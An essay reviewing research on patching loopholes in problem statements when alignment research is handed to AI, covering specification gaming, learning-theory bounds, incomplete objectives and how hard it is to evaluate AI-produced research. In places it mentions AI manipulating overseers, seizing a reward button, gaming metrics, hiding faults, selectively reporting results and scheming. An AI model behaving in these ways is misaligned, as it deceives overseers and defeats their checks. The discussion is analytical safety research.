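In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong describes a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its owner forbids it to break white vases, and it then breaks a blue one. The owner forbids that too, and the same thing happens with red, mauve-turquoise and black enamelled vases. Armstrong suggests treating these patches as examples and having the robot work out what they have in common, which is that it shouldn't break vases.

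He hoped this might extend much further. An AI with rules against breaking vases, vacuuming the cat, bleaching paintings and obeying drunk people might infer that it also shouldn't imprison small children. He left open whether any set of examples would be rich enough for that, and whether the AI might learn to manipulate the human instead.

One commenter was optimistic because neural networks tend to learn simple rules before complicated ones, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a separate rule for each colour of vase. Another replied that this helps only when the unwanted rule is more complicated. If people reward an AI by pressing a button, the simplest explanation of its rewards may be that they come from the button, and an AI that learns this will try to get the button pressed by any means.

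A third commenter thought the vase patches were unrealistically narrow. The commenter argued that when a grandfather shouts at a child for breaking a white vase, the child does not conclude that the other vases don't matter, and that people who patch real systems usually know enough to write a fairly general rule. The response was that the patches were meant to illustrate the point. In another reply on the page, the writer, apparently Armstrong, said they no longer really agreed with the post.

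Today's solvers can probably draw this inference easily. Almost anyone who reads that the poser has banned silence, vagueness and trivialities will realise that the replies should be informative, and so will a current language model. But the patches cover only the failures seen so far. They contain no direct warning about the true but misleading sentence from the clinical trial, because nobody has submitted a model that says such things. They are also consistent with a rule the poser doesn't want, which is to avoid whatever the poser has shown an ability to notice.

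Even a correct inference makes no difference if the poser still accepts solutions based only on the text. The poser could also require solutions to respect the evident aim of the rules, but then someone has to judge whether they do.

### Definitions that hold under pressure

A long series of patches can also be a sign that the people writing them lack the right concept. Arbital's *Patch resistance* gives an example from early AI. Programmers wanted a system to reason that a burglar alarm suggests a burglar, that earthquakes set off alarms, and that an alarm during an earthquake probably doesn't mean a burglar. They tried to express this in extensions of formal logic and kept having to add special cases. Causal models, which represent what causes what and with what probability, later captured all of it compactly without the special cases.

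John Wentworth hopes for something similar in alignment. His essay *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022) retells a story about a Soviet nail factory. When planners rewarded the number of nails, the factory made tiny, useless ones. The planners switched to total weight, and it made heavy lumps of steel. Wentworth proposes looking for what he calls the "true name" of a concept, a mathematical formulation that still works as intended under heavy optimization pressure.

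His main example is about secrecy. An engineer worries that a device leaks information about its internal signals by radio, so he designs it so that the radio signal has zero correlation with them. An adversary still extracts information with more elaborate statistics. For example, suppose the internal signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the radio broadcasts its square. The correlation is zero because the positive and negative cases cancel, but anyone who hears the broadcast can tell whether the internal signal was 0.

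Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another in any way at all. For variables *X* and *Y* it is

the sum over all pairs (*x*, *y*) of *p*(*x*, *y*) log₂ [*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*))],

where *p* is probability. It equals zero only if the variables are independent. In the example it is about 0.92 bits, out of the 1.58 bits needed to specify the internal signal. If the engineer gets it down to zero, no analysis of the radio signal alone will help the adversary, however clever it is.

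Commenters on *Why Agent Foundations?* objected that no one can confirm from a finite sample that a physical device leaks exactly nothing. Wentworth answered that approximation is not the problem. If a score is always within 1 point of a solution's true value, the top-scoring solution is at most 2 points worse than the best one, because the score can overrate the former by at most 1 point and underrate the latter by at most 1 point. Goodhart's law does serious harm only when the proxy is far off for some solution and the search finds that solution.

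Another commenter objects, more convincingly, that the radio signal and the device's electricity use might each reveal nothing about a secret key but together reveal all of it. For instance, for each digit of a binary key, the electricity use could follow a random coin flip, and the radio could show only whether the flip matches the digit. The formula is still correct, but the engineer has applied it to too few variables. To be safe, the engineer must include everything the adversary can observe, which is hard to list in the real world.

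People also disagree about whether the concepts in alignment have true names. Yudkowsky thinks that human values involve many independent details, so getting one right does not make the others right. Some commenters on *Why Agent Foundations?* likewise expect any account of human preferences to be messy. Wentworth replies that the value of a nail is complicated too, yet competitive markets and reputations produce good nails, and economists have clean mathematical descriptions of both. He also lists force, temperature and probability as vague intuitions that people eventually made exact. These examples show that true names exist, but they are all successes, so they are little help in estimating the chance of finding one for "misleading".

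Mutual information works surprisingly well on the running example. For any given question, the models that stay silent, answer "perhaps" or state a triviality each give the same reply whichever answer is correct, so their replies have zero mutual information with the correct answer. If the poser adds to the original statement that replies must carry substantial information about the correct answer, all three models are excluded and the honest model that sometimes expresses doubt is allowed again.

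The condition still has a loophole. Mutual information is the right measure of what an adversary with unlimited skill could extract, but it is only a proxy for what a person will understand. For example, a model could reply "Paris has many bridges" when the answer to a question is yes and "Paris has many museums" when it is no. Both sentences are true, and anyone who knows the code could work out the answer from the reply, but an ordinary user would not learn the answer.

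However, this loophole is much less tempting than silence was. The model can use the code only if it has the correct answers, and a solver with such a model could just as easily have it output them directly.

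## When patching ends, in mathematical models

The poser has to patch a loophole only if someone finds it before anyone finds the intended solution. An unattractive loophole, such as the code of bridges and museums, may never need a patch. So a problem statement can have many loopholes and still need few patches.

A small model makes this exact, though only as an illustration, because nobody has measured its quantities for a real alignment problem. Solvers find loophole *j* at random, at an average rate of λⱼ a year, and the intended solution at a rate of μ. Whenever they find a loophole, the poser notices it and patches the statement. The process ends when someone submits the intended solution.

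Consider one loophole on its own. It needs a patch if it turns up before the intended solution does, and by the earlier formula for two competing rates, the probability of that is λⱼ / (λⱼ + μ). Because the loophole needs either one patch or none, this probability is also the average number of patches it adds. Averages add up, so the expected number of patches before the intended solution arrives is

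the sum over all loopholes *j* of λⱼ / (λⱼ + μ).

A loophole nine times as easy to find as the intended solution adds 0.9 of a patch, and one a tenth as easy to find adds 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09.

| Loopholes in the statement | Chance that the first submission is unintended | Expected patches |
|---|---|---|
| ten, each nine times as easy to find as the intended solution | 99% | 9 |
| a thousand, each a tenth as easy | 99% | about 91 |
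| an endless series with rates μ, μ/2, μ/4, μ/8 and so on | 67% | about 1.3 |
| an endless series with rates μ, μ/2, μ/3, μ/4 and so on | 100% | infinite |

The first submission is almost certain to be unintended whether the statement has ten loopholes or a thousand. After nine patches, the statement that began with ten has one left, and the next submission has a 10% chance of being the intended solution. The statement that began with a thousand has 991 left, and that chance is still 1%. With a thousand loopholes, the poser needs 91 patches on average, but the number varies widely. The chance of needing fewer than 10 is about one in ten, as is the chance of needing more than 200.

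The poser can finish patching even if there are infinitely many loopholes. If each loophole is half as easy to find as the one before, nearly all of them are so obscure that researchers find the intended solution first. In general, the expected number of patches is at most the combined rate of all the loopholes divided by μ, because each term in the sum is less than λⱼ/μ.

With rates of μ, μ/2, μ/3 and so on, the terms are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and their sum grows without limit. It grows slowly, though, and the first million loopholes add only about 13 patches. The series can't be taken literally, because the combined rate is infinite and solvers would find infinitely many loopholes on the first day. It is better read as a warning about statements in which each remaining loophole is only slightly harder to find than the last.

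Recruiting more solvers of the same kind makes patches come sooner but doesn't change the expected number of patches. Solvers who understand the purpose reduce that number. If they discard nine in ten of the unintended solutions they find, it falls from 9 to 4.7 for the ten easy loopholes, and from 91 to 9.9 for the thousand hard ones.

### What software bugs suggest about the rates

Software engineers have used the same mathematics for decades. *Exponential Order Statistic Models of Software Reliability Growth* (Miller, 1985) describes a program with many bugs, each of which causes failures at its own rate until a programmer removes it. Miller proves that the number of bugs found in any period is finite if the sum of the rates is finite, and infinite otherwise.

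The rates in real programs seem to fall quickly. In experiments in which researchers debugged the same program repeatedly, the estimated rates fell by a roughly constant factor from each bug to the next, like the halving series in the table. Data from IBM fitted a power law instead, in which the rate of bug *i* is proportional to 1/*i* raised to some power. The sum of these rates is finite if the power is greater than 1. Both patterns are encouraging, but accidental programming bugs may follow a different pattern from the loopholes left by a poser who cannot put the purpose into words.

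The poser also can't easily tell from the patches so far whether loopholes are running out. In *Making Statistical Inferences About Software Reliability* (Miller, 1988), two curves for the number of bugs found over time nearly coincide at first. The first predicts 50 finds in the first 100 days and the second predicts 47, but over the next 100 days the first predicts another 50 and the second only about 27. Miller generated an artificial data set from the first curve, and its random scatter was at least as large as the gap between the two curves over the first 100 days. A poser who had made about 50 patches could likewise be unable to tell a steady supply of loopholes from one that was running low.

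Stronger evidence requires many attempts that find no loophole. If *n* independent solvers all fail to find one, then with 95% confidence the chance that the next solver succeeds is below about 3/*n*. With 300 solvers, that bound is about 1%. This holds only if the next solver comes from the same population, so 300 failed attempts may be a poor guide to what a newly released, stronger AI model will find.

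### Patches that open new loopholes

The expected number of patches is the same whether or not solvers find the loopholes independently of one another. The calculation assumes, however, that each loophole competes independently with the intended solution at constant rates. Real solvers learn, so these rates can change. A patch can serve as a hint and raise μ, and practice at finding loopholes can raise the rates of those that remain, as happened with EURISKO. Even software bugs can interact. Miller mentions a program with two bugs that failed more often than the sum of their separate failure rates would predict.

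The model also assumes that patches open no new loopholes. This assumption failed in Lenat's war game, and when it fails, many more patches may be needed. If every patch to the statement with ten easy loopholes closes one and opens another that is just as easy, there are always ten, and the odds are always 90 to 1 that a submission is unintended. The expected number of patches rises from 9 to 90.

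If every patch opens two new loopholes, the expected number of patches is infinite. The intended solution still turns up eventually, but the poser has an even chance of needing more than about 4,900 patches first. These figures assume that the new loopholes are as easy as the old ones. In the running example, the poser's condition about mutual information left a harder loophole, one that hardly anyone would bother to use.

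### Loopholes that the poser misses

So far the poser has noticed every unintended solution. Suppose instead that nine loopholes come up and the poser notices each independently with probability 0.9. The poser then notices all nine with probability 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. In the other 61% of cases, the poser accepts an unintended solution and stops, believing the problem is solved.

A thousand hard loopholes are worse, because the poser would miss about 100 of them. Together, those 100 are ten times as easy to find as the intended solution, so the chance of finding the intended solution first is about 1 in 11.

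Patching also ends when the poser mistakenly accepts a solution, and it ends sooner that way than through success. A poser who notices no loopholes makes no patches. A short history of patches is therefore weak evidence that a statement is good, unless there is a separate reason to trust the poser to notice loopholes. The model takes as given how often posers notice them, which depends on the people and the evidence they have.

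### Learning the purpose from corrections

The model assumes each patch closes only one loophole, which is too pessimistic when a poser learns something general from a mistake. Learning theory, the mathematical study of inferring rules from examples, gives bounds for that case.

In these terms, the problem statement is the poser's current guess at which solutions serve the purpose, and an unintended solution is an example where that guess is wrong. If the poser could list every rule that might define the purpose, each correction would eliminate some of them.

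Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, analyses the halving algorithm. A poser could use it with a list of 1,024 candidate meanings, one of which they know is right. The poser accepts a submission if most of the candidates that agree with every correction so far would accept it. If this verdict is wrong, at least half of the remaining candidates were wrong too, and the poser crosses them out. The first mistake leaves at most 512 candidates, the second leaves at most 256, and ten mistakes are enough to leave only the right one.

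In general, the halving algorithm makes at most log₂ *N* mistakes on a list of *N* candidates, even if an adversary chooses the submissions. For a million candidates, that is at most 19 mistakes. The bound is useful even for extremely long lists. Someone who writes 1,000 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can produce 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ different texts, most of them nonsense. If one of those texts captured the purpose exactly, the algorithm would need at most about 13,300 corrections.

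No one could carry this out, since it means checking every submission against 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ candidates. More fundamentally, the bound holds only if the right meaning is on the list, and Wentworth and Yudkowsky disagree about whether any text of reasonable length captures a concept like "misleading". Littlestone also assumes that every correction is true. If the poser even once mistakes an unintended solution for a good one, they will cross out the right candidate, and no later correction will restore it.

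The majority's verdicts may not match any statement that the poser could publish. *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with rankings. If the candidates are the three orders ABC, BCA and CAB, a majority puts A before B, another puts B before C, and another puts C before A. These verdicts form a circle, so no ranking agrees with all of them.

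If the poser may publish only rules from the list, each correction can eliminate far fewer candidates. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) gives an example that amounts to guessing a secret. Exactly one of 1,024 possible solutions is acceptable, and each candidate rule accepts a single solution and rejects the rest. If the poser publishes the rule that accepts only number 37, someone submits number 37, and the poser sees that it is no good, that eliminates only one candidate. In the worst case the poser needs 1,023 corrections, whereas halving would need at most ten.

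Halving makes fewer than ten mistakes here. Each solution is unacceptable under 1,023 of the candidates, so the majority rule accepts nothing. Its only mistake is to reject the one good solution, and correcting that mistake reveals the answer. But a solver has no reason to submit a solution the statement rejects, so the poser would probably wait forever for the correction.

### Wrong rejections stay hidden

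Solvers who want their work accepted show the poser where the statement accepts too much, but not where it rejects too much. For example, the ban on vagueness excluded the honest model, so nobody would have submitted it. A patch can exclude the solution the poser wants without the poser noticing. If it does, μ falls, perhaps to zero, and patching continues until the poser accepts something unintended or gives up.

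Braverman and colleagues show how much it matters whether the learner also hears about wrong rejections. In the guessing example, an incorrect rule wrongly accepts one solution, wrongly rejects another, and is right about the rest. If the learner hears about one of the two errors at random, with equal odds, each round has a one-in-two chance of revealing the answer, and the guessing usually ends within a few rounds. If the learner hears only about wrong acceptances, the guessing can again take 1,023 rounds.

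They prove a more general result for symmetric feedback, which depends only on where the published rule and the right rule disagree, not on which is which. For any finite list of candidates, a learner can expect to finish in a number of rounds proportional to the list's Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes an ideal learner would make in the worst case. This dimension never exceeds log₂ *N*. Feedback from solvers isn't symmetric, because solvers look only among the solutions that the published rule accepts.

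Researchers call this one-sided feedback apple tasting. Someone sorting apples finds out whether an apple is rotten by biting it, and learns nothing about the apples they throw away. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi et al., 2023) gives the example of a spam filter. Its users notice the junk it lets through, but often don't check the messages it blocks.

Raman and colleagues compare two simple cases. In the first, every kind of item except one is acceptable. The learner accepts everything until the bad kind turns up, and makes at most one mistake. In the second, only one of infinitely many kinds is acceptable. With full feedback the learner again needs only one mistake, but with apple-tasting feedback the number of mistakes keeps growing with the square root of the number of rounds. Patching therefore suits problems where most possible submissions are fine and the poser needs to rule out a few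 exceptions. Open alignment problems are probably closer to the second case, since good solutions to them are rare.

Unlike a spam filter, the poser can choose what to inspect. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) studies a learner who has all the items from the start and chooses which to examine next. If the right rule is among the candidates, then as the number of items *n* increases, the number of mistakes can stay below a fixed limit, grow no faster than the logarithm of *n*, grow roughly with the square root of *n*, or grow in proportion to *n*, depending on the set of candidate rules. When only one kind of item out of infinitely many is acceptable, mistakes still grow roughly with the square root of *n*, so choosing the order of inspection does not overcome the rarity of good items.

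The poser can look for wrongly excluded solutions with little effort by keeping a list of results they would be glad to receive and checking that every new version of the statement still accepts them. The ban on vagueness would have failed this test if the list had included the honest model. The list can contain only results the poser has already imagined, so it gives less protection to unfamiliar solutions.

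Corrections of both kinds don't guarantee quick progress either. Angluin describes a set of *N* rules, which she calls the double sunflower, where each rule accepts one item that all the others reject and rejects one item that all the others accept. A correction of either kind may eliminate only one candidate rule, and the learner may need *N* − 1 questions even with six types of question available.

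### Programs that repair themselves from counterexamples

Computer scientists have automated a process that closely resembles patching. In counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, one program, the learner, generates code that behaves correctly on a small set of example inputs. A second program, the verifier, checks the code against a formal specification of what it must do. If the verifier finds an input on which the code fails, it adds that input to the examples, and the learner tries again.

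*Using Program Synthesis for Program Analysis* (2015) contains a short proof that this loop ends when the number of possible inputs is finite. Each failure adds a new input to the examples, because the learner's code already works on all the existing ones. Once the examples include every possible input, code that works on the examples works on everything. The loop therefore repeats at most once for each possible input.

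That bound can be too large to be useful. A function that takes a single 64-bit number has about 18 quintillion possible inputs. People use the method because the learner usually generalises from far fewer examples, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it will.

Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, study how much the choice of counterexamples can help. If there are finitely many candidate programs, the process must end, since each counterexample eliminates at least the program that failed on it. But it may need at least as many counterexamples as the teaching dimension, roughly the number of examples a helpful teacher would need to single out the right program. If there are infinitely many candidates, the process may never end.

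According to *Are There Good Mistakes?* (2014), a learner of programs that always receives the smallest counterexample can solve exactly the same families of problems as one that receives arbitrary counterexamples. This suggests that always looking for the simplest loophole in the current statement would not help a poser fix statements they couldn't otherwise fix. It might still save time, since the result covers only which problems a learner can solve, not how quickly.

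In these models, the verifier has a complete formal specification of correct behaviour before the loop begins, and Jha and Seshia assume that its answers are always right. The loop repairs the code. The poser of a handed-off alignment problem is instead trying to repair the specification itself, and has only their own judgement to check it against.

### When a score leaves something out

The bounds from learning theory concern pass-or-fail judgements. For scored problems, *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a theorem about what happens when the score omits something that matters. Neth's numerical example is based on a model from the same paper.

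In that model, a robot with limited resources raises an incomplete score for as long as it can, while a person's utility *U* rises with every feature, including those the score omits. The theorem has two conditions:

1. For every level *u*, the possible states in which *U* is at least *u* form a compact set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
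2. At least one omitted feature can fall low enough.

Under these conditions, optimising the score eventually drives the person's utility down to any given level, however low. How far the omitted feature must be able to fall depends on that level and on the score. The theorem also has a converse. If the first condition fails, the robot can fully optimise some incomplete score without forcing utility permanently below a certain level.

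Neth's example, in which the score counts *x* and omits *y*, shows the effect of the second condition. In the example, *y* couldn't fall below 0, and the total ended at 4.25. If *y* could fall to −10, the robot would lower it that far, because this frees resources to raise *x* by another 0.07. The total would then be about −5.7. If *y* could fall to −100, the total would be about −95.7.

A bad solution to a research problem usually does limited harm, because the person who posed the problem can reject it and lose only the time it took. The robot, by contrast, changes the world as it works. In research, the theorem's unlimited losses require someone to accept the solution and use it. The model also assumes that all features compete for the same resources, but two qualities of an AI system may improve together. For example, a better method for making a system admit uncertainty might also make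 its answers more accurate, even if the score counts only one of these.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose updating the score while the robot is still working. They define a feature's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resources used when the feature is increased slightly. The person puts the features with the highest sensitivity into the score, lets the robot improve them for a short time, and then chooses again.

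Suppose Neth's example starts with *x* at 2 and *y* at 4, for a total of 6. A small amount of extra resources adds four times as much value if it goes to *x*, so the person tells the robot to raise *x*. As *x* rises and *y* falls, the total climbs to its maximum of 6.64. At that point, a small amount of extra resources would add the same value to either feature, and the person should switch the robot off. A robot that kept optimizing the same score would end with a total of 4.25.

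The score is still as incomplete as before, since it never includes more than one feature at a time. The person can benefit without a complete statement if they have a good sense of what matters most at the moment. This favours patching, and there is a proof that the process converges on the best possible state if the robot can also hold every unmentioned feature constant and the person always names the most and least sensitive features.

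The proof of steady improvement relies on three assumptions. First, the robot must be efficient, meaning it sacrifices an omitted feature only when doing so helps the score. An inefficient robot might destroy a great deal of *y* for a trivial gain in *x*, and the person's only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. Second, the robot must work slowly compared with how often the person intervenes. Third, the person must be able to see the state of the world and know which features are most sensitive.

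A poser who patches a statement after each submission meets the second requirement poorly, because the solver may have optimised the old score for months before the poser sees anything. Reviewing drafts would meet it better, but an AI agent can try hundreds of methods between reviews. The poser could shorten the interval or ask the solver to optimise less. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among several that discuss limiting optimisation. A prize could do this by paying nothing extra for scores above a threshold. In Neth's example the right threshold is *x* = 3.32, but one can calculate it only because the formula for true value includes *y*.

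## Whether the poser can recognise an unintended solution

A poser can patch a problem statement only after noticing that a solution misses the purpose. The models of patching took the chance of noticing as given, but it may be low, especially if the poser handed the problem off because it was too hard.

John Wentworth argues in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) that this is the main obstacle to having AI solve alignment. He starts with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert tries to explain that this is impossible, and the client concludes that it is possible in principle.

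Wentworth thinks this is what happens by default when a client tries to outsource thinking she could not do herself. With luck, the expert works out what she needs and ignores the incoherent parts of her request. But the expert may instead hand over something that looks right and hide its faults, which is presumably good for business. Both may wrongly believe they understand each other. Or a well-meaning expert may guess wrong about what she wants. Wentworth considers the sketch too optimistic, because its expert knows the subject, and a client that ignorant could easily have hired a charlatan.

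In Wentworth's AI example, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has proposed. A colleague inspects the model's internal workings and finds that it is only predicting what text usually follows such a question, not trying to deceive anyone. Their boss decides to trust the answer, even though it is a prediction about text and not a judgement of the plan. The example is dated because developers now train models to answer questions, but Wentworth expected real mistakes to be subtler anyway.

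Nobody in that office knows anything has gone wrong, so nobody will try to fix it. Wentworth considers whether better tools would help, and recalls an aircraft whose pilots kept retracting the landing gear by mistake because the landing gear and flap levers were identical. Putting a rubber wheel on the landing gear lever solved the problem, but someone first had to know which mistake the pilots were making. He therefore advises people who hope to hand alignment to AI to learn more about alignment themselves, since even partial understanding should improve their chances.

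### Whether checking is easier than doing

Commenters objected that this proves too much, because people often successfully outsource work they couldn't do themselves. They can do so because checking work is often easier than doing it. One commenter gave the example of the Moon landing, which was hard to engineer but easy to recognise, so President Kennedy could have offered a bounty for it without understanding rockets. The alignment researcher Jan Leike makes the general claim in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, using the example of a large program written by a language model. A person will struggle to find its bugs, but if a second model points out a suspected bug, the person can more easily tell whether it is real.

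Wentworth replied that successful outsourcing usually has another explanation. Often the client could have done the work, only wants to keep up appearances, or is buying something standardised, such as a simple will. In medicine, patients are easily fooled, but other doctors have some idea of what should work. He also described how his uncle, who is in the septic business, hired someone to write a customer-tracking app that turned out slow and buggy. His uncle noticed, but he couldn't afford to keep paying for whole apps until he found a competent programmer. Wentworth also doubts that his uncle knows how much better the app could be.

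A commenter answered that the uncle did recognise bad software without being able to code. That seems right for the faults he could see. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth is more concerned with faults people don't notice. He thinks most objects in his house have flaws he would have paid to avoid had he known about them. For instance, a badly placed screen makes his neck sore hours later, and he has to think to trace the pain back to it.

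One objection to the refrigerator example is that checking only has to be easier than doing, and hidden flaws in a refrigerator don't show that building a better one would be easier than finding them. This is a good reason to hand a problem off, but it helps less in deciding whether to accept a solution, because checking could be a hundred times easier than solving and still be too hard for the poser. Wentworth adds that one property nobody can verify is enough to block outsourcing if safety depends on it.

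Wentworth's 2023 essay doubts that people can evaluate ideas much better than they can invent them. A reviewer objects that, if this were true, someone who fully solved alignment would be no more able to convince others than someone with a wrong answer. Wentworth replied to a similar comment that people get better at checking ideas as they learn. On that view, it can be too early to hand off a problem even if the problem can be solved.

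### Missing the fault and not knowing the purpose

A poser can fail to recognise an unintended solution because they lack a relevant fact, or because they are unsure how to judge the facts they have. The poser would reject the true but misleading reply about the clinical trial if they knew that nobody in the trial had taken both medicines, but they may not know this. Suppose another model answers every question accurately but never mentions a grim prognosis unless the patient asks. The poser can know all the facts about this model and still be unsure whether it misleads people.

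More checking helps with the trial, but *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that human reviewers in controlled trials found between a quarter and a third of the errors or weaknesses that experimenters had inserted into manuscripts, and that training helped little. A poser who noticed one unintended solution in three would catch two in a row only one time in nine.

AI reviewers can do better. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and all the systems together caught 93, though he didn't measure false alarms. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where he had deleted information instead of adding a mistake. Posers could have the same trouble, because an unintended solution may contain no mistakes. A paper presenting the silent model could be correct throughout, and a reviewer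 would have to notice that the model never helps anyone.

Adding reviewers of the same kind may not help much. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine AI judges whose errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent votes.

Seeing how the solver worked helps more than seeing only the finished work. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) describes a test in which a classifier looked for four kinds of flaw in research by AI systems. It did about as well as chance when given only the finished paper, and much better when given the logs and code. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) gives the accuracies as 53.7% and 81.5%. One of the flaws was running many experiments and reporting only the flattering ones, which a reader can hardly detect without a record of the others. Someone still has to read the logs closely. *Automated alignment runs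 are hard to study* mentions a well-informed researcher who missed an agent gaming its metric.

There is also evidence that posers who know a problem well can recognise poor work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions of two unpublished AI papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The original authors then graded the agents' papers and confidently rejected both. These graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but AI reviewers had already raised many of the same issues. The result supports Wentworth's advice to understand the problem first. It is less encouraging for posers who hope to save labour, because these posers had already spent months on the questions.

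None of these checks settles the case of the grim prognosis. In a similar example from a comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, an AI gives a shopper a mathematical proof that a certain refrigerator is best according to the shopper's own long-term values. The shopper might follow every step and still not know whether the proof's assumptions about those values are correct.

Sometimes a solution helps the poser work out the problem's purpose. When an AI system solved one version of a vaguely worded problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős, it wasn't clear whether he had meant that version. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), participants in an online forum then identified the version they took to be the real problem, and AI solved that too. But this can be slow. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), the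 longest step was checking whether correct solutions were new and addressed the intended problem.

### Research with and without a score

How often a poser will fail in either way depends on the research. Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds by how people evaluate them.

| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "number go up" | by reading a score | lowering the rate at which a model flatters users |
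| normal science | by interpreting experiments, testing predictions and checking mathematics | finding out how a model trained on easy tasks behaves on harder ones |
| conceptual research | by thinking and arguing | describing a way that AI might become dangerous before anyone can test it |

Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of evaluating normal science but a weaker one in conceptual fields such as philosophy and futurism, where they argue and reach a view but never learn the answer. He considers much alignment research normal science and is fairly optimistic about handing it to AI. AIs could then do huge amounts of this work to find better ways of evaluating the conceptual part. For example, they could test many methods of supervising AI on questions whose answers people already know.

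The plan depends on how much conceptual work has to come first. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build AI as good as the best human alignment researchers without major conceptual advances. He concedes that even then, someone would have to combine many kinds of evidence to judge whether the system is safe, which is partly conceptual work.

A single problem can involve all three kinds. A flattery score is a number, and an experiment can test whether a method still works on new users. Whether the score measures what worried the poser is a conceptual question.

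A poser who can't judge a solution directly may be able to judge the process that produced it. Someone who doesn't understand string theory can still ask who wrote a textbook on it and how they worked. Carlsmith notes that people often have good evidence that a human colleague is honestly trying to do good research, but that such evidence may be harder to get for an AI.

He is also somewhat reassured that businesses need good evaluation too, so they will pay to improve it. A comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research* gives a reason not to rely on this: companies can ultimately judge work on AI capabilities by objective measures such as revenue, but for alignment there may be nothing beyond human judgement.

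### Errors that review does not remove

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) ask what happens when that judgement is wrong in a consistent way. They assume that the AI agents doing the research are not trying to sabotage it. They focus on what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which people's judgement is systematically flawed. A lack of criteria isn't enough to make a task hard to supervise. People reliably recognise buses in photographs, even though it is difficult to write down what makes something a bus. It is harder to judge what an honesty test on today's model implies about a much more capable one, and people may repeatedly get it wrong in the same direction.

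If developers train agents on such judgements, the agents learn to produce work that reviewers approve of, and the remaining errors will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no one thinks to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it.

Human science contains undetected errors too, but later work often exposes them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through a substance called the aether, an idea physicists abandoned after new experiments and Einstein's theory of special relativity. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment can't rely on this kind of correction, because the decisive evidence might be a dangerous system that someone has already deployed. Their argument applies less to a narrow problem whose solution people can test on a harmless model,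 since the poser may then get many chances to patch the problem statement.

Individually sound results can also lead to a false conclusion when someone combines them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model isn't scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden objective. Suppose each experiment has an 80% chance of finding nothing suspicious in a model that isn't scheming, and a 20% chance in one that is. If the two possibilities seemed equally likely beforehand, ten clean and independent results make the odds against scheming 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to 1.

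Suppose all ten experiments rely on the same theory of how models behave, and the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, a scheming model looks clean as often as any other. The odds then drop to about 10 to 1. A hundred more experiments based on the same theory would hardly change the odds, and someone who reviewed the papers one at a time might find nothing to criticise.

A comment on the forum version, *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, predicts that people will distrust AI research instead of being fooled by it. They will know that some of it is bad but not which parts, and might learn no more from millions of AI papers than from thousands of human ones. This would waste much work but create less false confidence. However, people would still need to know how much to discount the research. Another commenter cites the models that banks used to price bundles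 of loans before the 2008 crisis. Analysts had estimated the correlations between risks using data from a period when house prices only rose, and they could not have found the problem by combining those estimates more carefully.

Anthropic responds to Bowkis and colleagues by having its agents work on failures for which objective benchmarks already exist, so that a fallible human doesn't have to judge each result. This is sensible, but it turns the work into Carlsmith's first kind, and people must still judge whether the benchmark is good. A commenter who tests robots and similar machines suggests measuring which situations the tests have covered, searching for the missing ones, and turning each failure found into an ordinary check. This is patching with an organised search for loopholes, and the commenter admits that the search has no natural end and that some gaps are obvious only in hindsight.

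Bowkis and colleagues discuss two remedies, neither of which is ready. One is to train agents on tasks that people can judge and rely on the skill carrying over to tasks they can't. For example, an agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it also learns to design better ones. But if the existing tests measure honesty poorly, the agent may learn only how models behave on bad tests. And no one can directly measure whether the skill has carried over without being able to judge the harder task.

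The other remedy is scalable oversight, in which AI helps people evaluate work that is too hard for them alone. In one version, two AI systems debate a claim until the dispute comes down to a point that a person can judge. This works best if the claim depends on a chain of clear steps. In alignment, some of the smaller questions, such as how relevant an experiment is, will still be matters of judgement. The answers will also be probabilities that depend on one another, and existing methods can't recombine them satisfactorily.

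### Training AI to know better than its overseers

Joshua Clymer is more hopeful that skills will carry over. In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to* (2025), he responds to the worry that AI trained by confused people will repeat their confusion. He proposes that people grade how an agent forms its opinions, by asking whether it responds sensibly to evidence and identifies what it doesn't know. Developers would choose questions the graders have no strong views on, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment. He compares the graders to sweepers in curling, who guide the stone in the right direction without placing it on the target.

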